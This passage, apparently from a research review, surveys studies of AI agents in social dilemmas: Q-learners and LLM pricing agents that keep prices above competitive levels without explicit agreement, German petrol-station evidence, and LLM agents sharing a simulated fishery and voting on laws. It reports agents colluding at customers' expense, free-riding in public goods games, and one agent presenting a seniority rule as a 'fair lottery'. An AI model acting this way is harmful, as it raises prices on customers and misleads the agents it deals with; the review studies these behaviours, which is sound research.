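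The learners needed patience and memory to reach high prices. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Because the price list was coarse, rounding the competitive price up to the next listed price was enough to give a gain of about 12%, and learners that could not remember past prices did only slightly better than that.

### A forced price cut

High prices can result from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. To look for punishment, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and then let both sellers follow their learned policies. The most common price before the cut was 1.78. The average responses that Calvano and colleagues report for a cut to 1.62, roughly the most profitable one in the short run, work out as follows:

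| Round | Seller forced to cut | Other seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 3 onwards | Gradual rise | Gradual rise |
| Usually within 5–7 rounds | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Under the demand formula, the first seller earns about 35 instead of 32 in round 1 but only about 25 in round 2, so it loses more in the second round than it gained in the first. Over the whole episode, such a price cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by about 3% on average and was unprofitable in 97% of cases.

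Cooperation therefore survived this shock. The learners never used Grim Trigger, presumably because a single exploratory price cut would have trapped them in low prices. Like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, their policies led back to cooperation.

Two details make the response look like punishment. The seller that had cut its price lowered it again in round 2, even though its rival had still been charging 1.78. After a tiny forced cut to 1.74, both sellers dropped their prices to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices merely drifting back to their resting point would not first move further away from it.

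### Punishment or untested habits?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same response to a price cut. They then froze the policies, ran further tests, and concluded that there was no punishment mechanism.

One test forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. Its rival responded much as it would to a price cut, lowering its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This is inconclusive, because a rule that defends one particular pair of prices could punish any departure from it. The return to high prices is also weak evidence. When both sellers' policies are fixed, their current prices determine their next prices, so prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of the pairs of trained sellers, every starting point led to the same prices or cycle. Even pairs of sellers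 with random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took almost three times as long as trained pairs.

The result hardest to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' conclusions is the gain from the best possible deviation. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, but a seller that knew its rival's policy and could plan a series of prices against it would have earned 17.5% more on average. Only one pair had both sellers already doing the best they could against each other.

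Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their runs reached a Nash equilibrium and that imperfect replies caused an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only a seller that departs once from its usual price and then returns to its learned policy. They also trained their main set of pairs differently, for a fixed two million rounds with a reset every 10,000, instead of until the policies stopped changing. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, without resets, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%, so the difference in training may explain part of the disagreement.

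An older objection is that the learners explore too little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount an experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which short-sighted learners stopped charging high prices once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not tried. Outdated estimates also sustain the false equilibrium between memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In a reply, also titled *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that learners which explore at random, as theirs do, learn genuine collusion.

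In the 2020 results, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning was slow. This gives some support to the view that high prices didn't come only from a lack of exploration, since if they had, more exploration should have lowered them. Still, exploration had almost stopped by the time the policies settled, so the learners had little chance to discover a profitable series of price cuts against their rival's final policy.

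The evidence suggests that the learned response deters a single price cut, but not a seller that can plan ahead. The 17.5% gain assumes that the rival has stopped learning. A rival that kept learning might wipe it out.

### Training time and changes in the market

With mid-range settings, the learners took about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour, the average in German petrol retailing according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), though profits begin to rise much earlier. The same paper finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, but only in some runs. It also explains that learners pick up little about cooperation in the early rounds because a rival that sets prices at random doesn't punish anyone, so the best reply to it cannot be a collusive policy.

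Firms could train their software in simulation first, but what it learns with one rival barely carries over to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the new pairs learned, and they settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at somewhat lower profits than before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the policies after changing the pairs, and prices stayed low. Prices had been 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and they fell to 13%.

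Other changes weakened cooperation less. Random swings in demand lowered the profit gain to between 70% and 80%, and the gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Cooperation weakened more when a seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

Calvano and colleagues mostly paired learners of the same kind. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment that paired a Q-learner with a faster-learning deep Q-network. The deep Q-network exploited the Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

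### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had detailed price records for every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018, when algorithmic pricing software became widely available.

The records did not show which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these three measures came within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

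A well-run station might both adopt pricing software and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's decision does not depend on any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised the margin between retail and wholesale prices by 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that better demand prediction alone does not explain the increase.

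The comparison of areas with exactly two stations is more revealing:

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

The exact size is uncertain, because an earlier draft by Assad and colleagues put the second figure at 28%. In the version published in 2024, they also found the pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing.

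Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Both findings are consistent with the software slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

These findings do not prove that the programs learned to cooperate, because the researchers could not see the software or tell whether it learned. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, had many customers in Germany, so competing stations may have been using the same program. The speed of automated pricing could also explain the findings. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automated pricing can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies, because a seller gains little from a price cut that its rival's software will match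 within minutes. The study is therefore much better evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that the programs learned to cooperate.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested LLM agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Every round, each agent received up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written the round before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

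Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and a later version of the paper reported the same result with GPT-5.2. Profits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated that long-run profit mattered most, and were lower, though still above the competitive level, when it mentioned that a lower price would sell more units.

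Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written worries about price wars affected their prices. They rewound a run, replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that advised against starting a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then charged substantially more. This is more direct evidence of a motive than exists for the Q-learners, though the evidence concerns the agents' expectations about their rivals, which may have come from their training text.

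High prices among LLM agents are easy to disrupt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 for up to 1,000 rounds:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Only one agent sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
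| An LLM agent and a Q-learner with a frozen policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to the difference in algorithms. The change of partner may also contribute, because these Q-learners had trained with another Q-learner, and Q-learners paired with a new Q-learner also stop cooperating at first.

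The same tests with GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, which has the same competitive price, a monopolist would charge only 31% more, so these agents probably set their price too high to maximize their own profits. Telling them to avoid collusion brought their price down to 29% below the competitive level. Short-sighted pairs charged equally little without that instruction, which looks more like bad pricing than healthy competition.

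How a firm uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. LLM agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set a price every round. Pairs of LLM agents moved towards the competitive price when they worked from summaries and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, updating only every 25 rounds. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

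### Who benefits

The demand formula also shows what the sellers' cooperation costs their customers. Economists usually measure the customers' benefit in such a market as

25 × ln(1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

When both sellers raise their prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level, consumer surplus falls by about 39 and the sellers' combined profit rises by about 23. About a fifth of the customers who used to buy stop buying.

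This would be a success by total reward, the usual score in the orchard and at the river, because that score includes only the agents that act. The quick return to high prices after a forced cut would even look like cooperative resilience. If the score included customers, the same behaviour would be a loss of 16, and a shock that permanently ended it would be an improvement. Anyone who trains or judges agents by how well they cooperate therefore has to decide first whose welfare to include.

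Customers pay the same whether punishment or an untested habit keeps the price at 1.78, but the difference matters to a regulator looking for a remedy. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, and these learners make none. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pairings instead, for example through new entrants, but sellers that keep learning can rebuild their cooperation with a new rival. Keppo and colleagues favour limits on data-sharing and a greater variety of algorithms.

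## Language models sharing a fishery

The pricing programs kept prices high without an explicit agreement. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave LLM agents a shared resource and let them make agreements in plain language. Several research groups have since reused its simulation, GovSim, with newer models and different rules.

### One month at the lake

Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and all five fish at the same time. The agents then see how much each one caught and discuss it freely. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

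The agents can take 10 tons each for as long as they like, but 15 tons each empties the lake in the second month:

| Tons of fish | Each agent asks for 10 | Each agent asks for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of month 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Left after fishing | 50 | 25 |
| Start of month 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Left after fishing | 50 | 0 |
| Total catch per agent | 120 over twelve months | 25 on average |

In the second month of the greedier scenario, the agents request a total of 75 tons, but the lake holds only 50, so they get 10 each on average.

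Smaller departures are more tempting. Suppose one agent takes 15 tons while the others take 10. This leaves 45 tons, which grow to 90. To refill the lake, the group has to cut its next total catch from 50 tons to 40. If the agents share the cut equally, each gives up 2 tons. The greedy agent is still 3 tons ahead, but the group is 5 tons behind.

The agents remember earlier catches and conversations and can reason about them before they choose, while the models' weights stay fixed during play. The agents decide one month at a time instead of writing a complete strategy as code in advance. Their instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or restraint.

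Piatti and colleagues counted how many months each lake survived and what share of runs lasted all twelve. They also scored equality out of 100, using the measure from the orchard experiments. Their efficiency score is the group's total catch as a percentage of the 600 tons it could take at 10 tons per agent per month. Their over-usage score is the percentage of individual catches above the sustainable level.

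### Results from 2024

GovSim tells the same arithmetic as three stories. Besides the fishery, there is a pasture where shepherds decide how many sheep to graze, and a river that factory owners pollute. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each story. These are the combined results:

| Model | Runs lasting twelve months | Average months survived | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55% |
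| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30% |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 17–20% |

The best model preserved the resource in 8 of its 15 runs, while most models destroyed it almost at once. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, which was too late to help many of these groups. All the models in the table are now old, so their 2024 scores are not a guide to what language models can do today.

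### Talking, and asking "what if everyone did this?"

Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by removing it for the four models that had survived at least some runs. Overuse of the resource rose by about a fifth. When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. More than half of their messages were negotiation, most of the rest were information sharing, and only about 1% were excuses or threats of punishment. An agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

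In another test, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink by the next month. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The added sentence raised average survival by four months and each agent's total catch by 29 units.

However, the sentence also included the sustainable amount, which the simulation had calculated, so an agent could follow it without any interest in morality. The later replications help separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of being given the number.

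### A selfish newcomer

In another test, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a way of sharing, then added a fifth agent as a shock. They instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and it could not see what had happened before it arrived.

The average equality score was 31.3, down from 94.4 in the ordinary runs, and cooperation sometimes collapsed. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a very large catch in month four. The others then discussed the limit with it, and it reduced its catches in later months.

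An equality score of 31.3 is very low for five agents, since the lowest possible score is 20, when one agent takes everything. If four agents shared equally and the fifth took the rest, the fifth would need about 89% of the total catch to produce this score. Such a large share is hard to reconcile with a newcomer that soon conformed to the group, so the run with the successful discussion was probably not typical.

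The newcomer was both selfish and unaware of the existing limit, so the experiment changed two things at once. A well-meaning newcomer that had missed three months of discussion might also have overfished at first. Testing such a newcomer would show how much of the damage came from selfishness.

### Repeating the experiment

Two groups repeated the work in 2025. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated only the fishery, with eight of the original models and three runs for each. These models passed or failed as they had before, and one of the additional models, DeepSeek-V3, almost matched the best possible catch. The table compares ordinary runs with runs that included the universalization sentence:

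| Model | Months survived | Catch per agent | Months with the sentence | Catch with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |

GPT-4o's result is the most informative. Without the sentence, it already kept the fishery from collapsing, but it caught much less than it could have. With the sentence, it caught 45 tons more per agent. A moral reminder to think of others would be unlikely to make a cautious fisher take more, but learning the exact limit would, so the sentence seems to work largely by giving the model that limit.

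*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026), a third replication, similarly found that prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), the other replication from 2025, also largely reproduced the original results. It found that older models benefited most from explicit limits, while newer models coped better when the limits were only implied.

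Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the lake from collapsing for all twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three, the lake collapsed after a month. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tons agreed to a DeepSeek agent's proposal of 10 tons each. This persuasion came after the first harvest, when a group with several heavy fishers had already lost most of its stock. The outcome also depended on which stronger model was in the group. Four GPT-4 Turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, even though five GPT-4 Turbo agents never failed.

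### Universalization as a learning rule

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the same question into Q-learning. Agents in its fishery choose from eight catch sizes between 0 and 50 tons and learn from their own catches with a discount factor of 0.9. They do not use language models or talk to each other.

Five ordinary Q-learners learned to ask for about 48 tons each from a full lake, and emptied it in the first month. A Kant-Q agent instead estimates the value of each catch size assuming that everyone chooses it. It receives a yes-or-no signal for whether all the agents chose the same catch that month, and updates its estimate only if they did. The other agents' learning then no longer changes the value of each action, so the moving-target problem disappears.

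But five agents that choose at random from eight catch sizes all pick the same one only once in 4,096 months on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the agents a shared random seed, so that they all explored in the same order. Every agent then learned to take the sustainable 10 tons from a full lake, and groups of 200 did as well as groups of five when the lake was proportionally larger. Groups of five that explored separately lasted only 5.4 months on average.

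This solution suits a designer who controls every agent. A Kant-Q agent that meets a constant defector does not detect or punish it, and learns nothing from months when their choices differ. Selfish trial and error led ordinary Q-learners straight to collapse in a fishery similar to GovSim's, so when LLM agents in GovSim conserve the lake without such training, their restraint must come from their earlier training, their instructions or their conversations.

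### Newer models, different rules

Two later studies tested newer language models in GovSim, but both changed the experiment, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the effect of prompts that describe how the agents regard each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied agents that cannot communicate.

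| | Piatti and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fifteen models from 2024 or earlier | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-35B with its thinking mode off |
| Agents | 5 | 3 or 5 | 5 in the main test |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added to the prompt | Nothing in the basic test | Friendly, hostile or neutral relations | A numbered label and a method of reasoning |
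| Randomness in the model's output | None (temperature 0) | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 0.7 |
| Main score | Share of runs lasting twelve months | A weighted mix of several measures | Average share of the twelve months survived |

Shen and colleagues told the agents, for example, that they liked or disliked one another, or that they trusted or distrusted each other's statements. Every agent saw all these relations. The researchers compared entirely friendly groups of three with entirely hostile ones, across four models and three kinds of relation. Friendly groups clearly managed the lake better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The other two, both with Qwen-3-32B, were inconclusive.

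The effect of friendly relations, compared with a prompt that mentioned no relations, depended on the model. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with both prompts, Llama-3.3-70B often improved with friendly relations, and the other two models improved in some cases and did worse in others. Stating that all relations were neutral also produced different results from leaving them out. The comparison with hostile groups therefore shows mainly that hostility does damage, not that agents should always have friendly instructions.

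The agents of Yuan and colleagues had to coordinate by watching one another's catches. Average survival, converted from percentages into months, depended heavily on the method of reasoning in the prompt:

| Instruction to each agent | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others' actions, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Work out a division from the shared situation | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

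Some agents under the first instruction correctly worked out that half the stock had to remain, and then each asked for the entire other half. A lone fisher could safely take 50 tons from a full lake, but five such agents would ask for 250 tons in total.

Prediction created a different problem, because an agent that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take its own share first. Yuan and colleagues blame this for the poor results of prompts based on prediction. It can't be the whole explanation, since the agents that predicted lasted longer in the fishery than those that simply took the most useful action.

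The third instruction, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, tells agents to recognise when one agent's use leaves less for the rest, and to divide that resource into shares. Like the universalization sentence, it gives the agents part of the solution. Groups given this instruction still failed occasionally. In longer runs, they would harvest correctly for many months and then, in one month, divide the whole stock among themselves instead of the sustainable half. Because the damage is permanent, a group that made this mistake in only 5% of months would survive a full year just 54% of the time.

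None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 under the original rules. DeepSeek-V3 passing the fishery without help in 2025 is the clearest sign of progress, but Qwen3.5, a newer model, still failed when its agents could not talk. Researchers have changed the game further by letting agents pass laws, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), or elect leaders.

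### Does better reasoning help?

Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures on poor foresight. They gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills and compared its accuracy with how long its groups had survived. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch while acting alone accounted for 92% of the differences in survival between models. Accuracy at working out the sustainable catch from a belief about what others would do accounted for 82%.

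These correlations across models can't show that the failing models lacked foresight in particular, since models that do well on one such test tend to do well on others. The universalization experiment is stronger evidence, because several models that had failed succeeded when given the missing calculation.

A year later, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents played fifteen rounds of a public goods game without talking. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which was then multiplied by 1.6 and split equally.

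Agents first chose between two groups. In one, members got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
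| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and enforced cooperation mostly by punishing, whereas all the models rewarded more than they punished. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff when nobody could enforce cooperation.

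This finding is consistent with the earlier one because the two games reward foresight differently. In the earlier game, if all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Looking further ahead doesn't make contributing more profitable unless it influences what others do later, and the agents could not build reputations because their labels changed every round. In the fishery, if five agents catch all the fish right away, each gets 20 tons instead of 120. Even a purely selfish agent should want to avoid that loss if it can foresee it.

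Better reasoning can therefore help an agent conserve a lake or free-ride on a public good. It doesn't guarantee fairness in the fishery, because an agent that maximized only its own catch could preserve the stock and still try to take 15 tons while the others took 10. In GovSim, van Erven and colleagues found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general models of similar size, as the foresight explanation predicts.

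There are also reasons to doubt that reasoning caused the free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly compared different models, which differ in much more than how long they reason. The three versions of o3-mini allow a fairer comparison, and their average contribution rose with reasoning effort. But the high-effort version also free-rode more often, and it was run only once. The instructions did not give the agents a goal. o1-mini interpreted the task as maximising its own payoff, but a model can reason equally well about how to benefit the group.

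Later results further weaken the link with reasoning. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of modern models in four social dilemmas, found that models with and without extended reasoning mostly defected when the game included nothing to support cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. A model's developer helped predict how much it cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, when its partner could no longer respond. Differences in training probably matter at least as much as reasoning ability.

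Reasoning seems to make models follow the incentives more closely. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without extended reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was always best for them, which the other models did not. A model can be erratic when it answers without explicit reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it saw no earlier rounds, almost never when it saw one, 99% of the time when it saw three, and never when it saw five.

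### A familiar story

An agent might conserve the fish because it recognises a story about overfishing. Newer models may also have been trained on GovSim itself, since Piatti and colleagues published the simulation and its prompts.

The wording of the story affects how well the agents cooperate. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematics but replaced the lake with a shared house, where the agents had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models had emptied the lake within two months, but they kept the house livable for all twelve. Some groups discussed taking turns, an idea that never came up in the fishery. The models may have been drawing on training text about household chores, or trying harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

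But recognition doesn't explain all the differences. Models did better in the fishery than in the pasture, even though the pasture is Hardin's own example and probably the most famous. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because agents have to keep track of both sheep and grass. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) moved the dilemma to a less familiar setting, in which four LLM agents with solar power share an electricity reserve. They overdrew it, although a calculated plan showed that they could have sustained it. The rules also differ from GovSim's, so this is only weak evidence that the agents overdrew the reserve because the setting was unfamiliar.

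Changing the numbers would be a more direct test. If the remaining fish increased by half each month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch from a full lake would be about 6.7 tons per agent. Agents that had remembered "10 tons each" would start the second month with 75 tons and the third with 37.5, and would empty the lake that month. Agents that understood the problem would fish less from the start.

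## A shrinking fishery whose members write the rules

Agents can save a lake by fishing less only if the smaller catch still feeds everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, modifies GovSim's fishery to study what happens when it doesn't. Five LLM agents each need 7 tons of fish a round to survive, and the lake may shrink while they fish. They can respond by passing laws that bind them all, including laws that expel a member. Rehm calls this version GovSim-SelfGovern.

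### Three lakes

The lake starts full at 100 tons. As in GovSim, the fish left after each harvest double, up to whatever the lake can hold. In one condition the capacity stays at 100. In the other two it falls by up to 15 tons a round until it reaches 65 or 56. A full lake can keep supplying half its capacity every round:

| | Plenty | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final capacity in tons | 100 | 65 | 56 |
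| Sustainable catch per round at that capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Five agents' needs per round | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Half the capacity, summed over twelve rounds | 600 | 420 | 379.5 |
| Five agents' needs over twelve rounds | 420 | 420 | 420 |

An agent that catches less than 7 tons can draw on savings. If these don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good. Under duress, the early surplus exactly covers the later shortfall, so all five agents can survive if they save it. Under fatal scarcity, the surplus is too small, and the lake can eventually feed only four.

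At that stage, agents who take only what they need still destroy the lake. From 56 tons, a catch of 35 leaves 21, which grow to 42. Another catch of 35 leaves 7, which grow to 14, and the next harvest takes the rest. Every round of delay also lowers the number of agents the lake could support from then on:

| Stock before the harvest | Agents it can feed indefinitely |
|---|---|
| 56 | 4 |
| 42 | 3 |
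| 14 | 1 |

When fish were plentiful, GPT-5.4 Mini agents caught exactly what they needed, shared it equally and never failed. Under fatal scarcity, their fishery collapsed after seven rounds in all ten runs, whether or not they could pass laws.

Rehm describes fatal scarcity as a condition in which the five members cannot all survive by fishing alone. That is true if the group always leaves half the lake's capacity. But under the paper's stock equation, a group could catch about 430 tons if it never left more fish than the smaller lake could use, saved every surplus and emptied the lake in the last round. This would require nearly perfect planning over twelve rounds.

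### Laws written as programs

After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, fine agents that exceed the cap, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove members. The simulation first runs the law on a copy of the game and returns it for repair if, for example, it would create fish out of nothing. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the immediate effects, but not the program. If a majority approves, the law runs again every round until the agents repeal it.

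A cap may not leave an agent with less than the 7 tons it needs, counting its savings. Five agents without savings therefore can't bind themselves to catch less than 35 tons in total, even when the lake yields only 28. Almost half of all proposals were caps, but once savings had run out, no cap could have lowered the total limit to match the yield.

Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. The baseline was groups that could talk but not pass laws. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved:

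| Condition | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in plenty was significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The effect also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

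A few groups failed because they fished too little. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 kept the 100-ton lake from collapsing in every run and never exceeded the sustainable catch, yet on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived. Presumably some of them took less than they needed out of caution. GovSim's original agents had no minimum need, so such restraint could not kill them.

### Why groups rejected the laws that could have saved them

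Under fatal scarcity, a group without reserves almost has to become smaller. The agents often drafted laws to do this and then voted them down. Across all three conditions, the self-governing groups made 2,171 proposals:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Support poorer agents | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Remove an agent that the ballot names | 16.9% | 1.6% |
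| Remove an agent later, with nobody named yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The removal laws set a rule and rarely named specific agents in the code. The trial run then showed which agents the rule would remove. Agents often voted against their own proposals after discovering that the rule would remove them.

Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed. Agents named for removal voted yes 6% of the time, and the rest voted yes only 18% of the time.

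The exception passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it. It was described as a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Since all had started together, it kept the first on the list. This run, which left a single agent, was the only success under fatal scarcity and accounts for the 2.5%. It counted as a success because Rehm's measure treats starvation as failure but not expulsion.

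To find out what voters objected to, Rehm took a law that one group had passed and changed the stock level at which it would remove an agent. When the removal would happen immediately and the ballot named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When it would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, 54.7% were. A follow-up varied naming and timing separately:

| | Ballot names the victim | Ballot names nobody |
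|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls | 33.0% | 55.0% |

The timing of a removal thus made more difference than whether the victim was named. Naming the victim mainly affected the victim's own vote. For later removals, it lowered approval by 38.6 percentage points when the voter was the victim and by 5.5 points when the victim was someone else.

With the usual summary on the ballot, two-thirds of the voters' explanations for their votes on the postponed law mentioned the removal, so they had not simply overlooked it. Some support for postponement may be reasonable, since a conditional removal might never happen. Of 66 such laws that groups passed in the full game, only 24 were followed by an actual removal in the same run. But waiting until the stock reaches 10 tons is too late, because if a single agent takes 7 tons, the remaining 3 grow to only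 6, less than the agent needs for the next round.

Groups that removed someone early survived more often. All seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The numbers are small, and groups that acted early may have been managing better anyway, but the lake can feed fewer agents over time, which is a clear reason why delay would hurt.

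A few added words also changed how agents voted on removal. On single ballots about a lake of 56 tons, 34% accepted their own removal. A note that invoked communal duty and promised to reward sacrifice raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Support for removing someone else fell by 28 points when a note required evidence of wrongdoing and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when agents were told that the removed agent would die.

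### More reasoning or a full treasury

Under fatal scarcity, success rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, or eleven runs out of forty, when the agents reasoned at length before proposing laws and voting. Starting them with 100 tons in the treasury instead produced the same increase.

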